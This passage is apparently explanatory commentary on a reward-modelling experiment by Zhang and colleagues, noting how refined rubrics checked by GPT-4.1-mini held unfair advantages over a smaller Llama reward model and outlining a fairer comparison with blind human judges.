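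The comparison still gives the refined rubrics advantages over the reward model. GPT-4.1-mini checked the rubric criteria, while the reward model was a much smaller Llama model. The best rubrics also drew on answers from 16 leading models, while the reward model learned from the answers of only one strong model and the initial policy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have trained reward models successfully on far larger collections of answers.

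The reward models in this experiment also were not trained adversarially or on Crome's edited pairs, so the result is little evidence of how a reward model with those fixes would perform. A fairer test would give both approaches the same strong answers and similar computation, then train identical policies on problems with known solutions. People who had seen neither the rubrics nor the reward scores could then judge whether the reasoning was sound.
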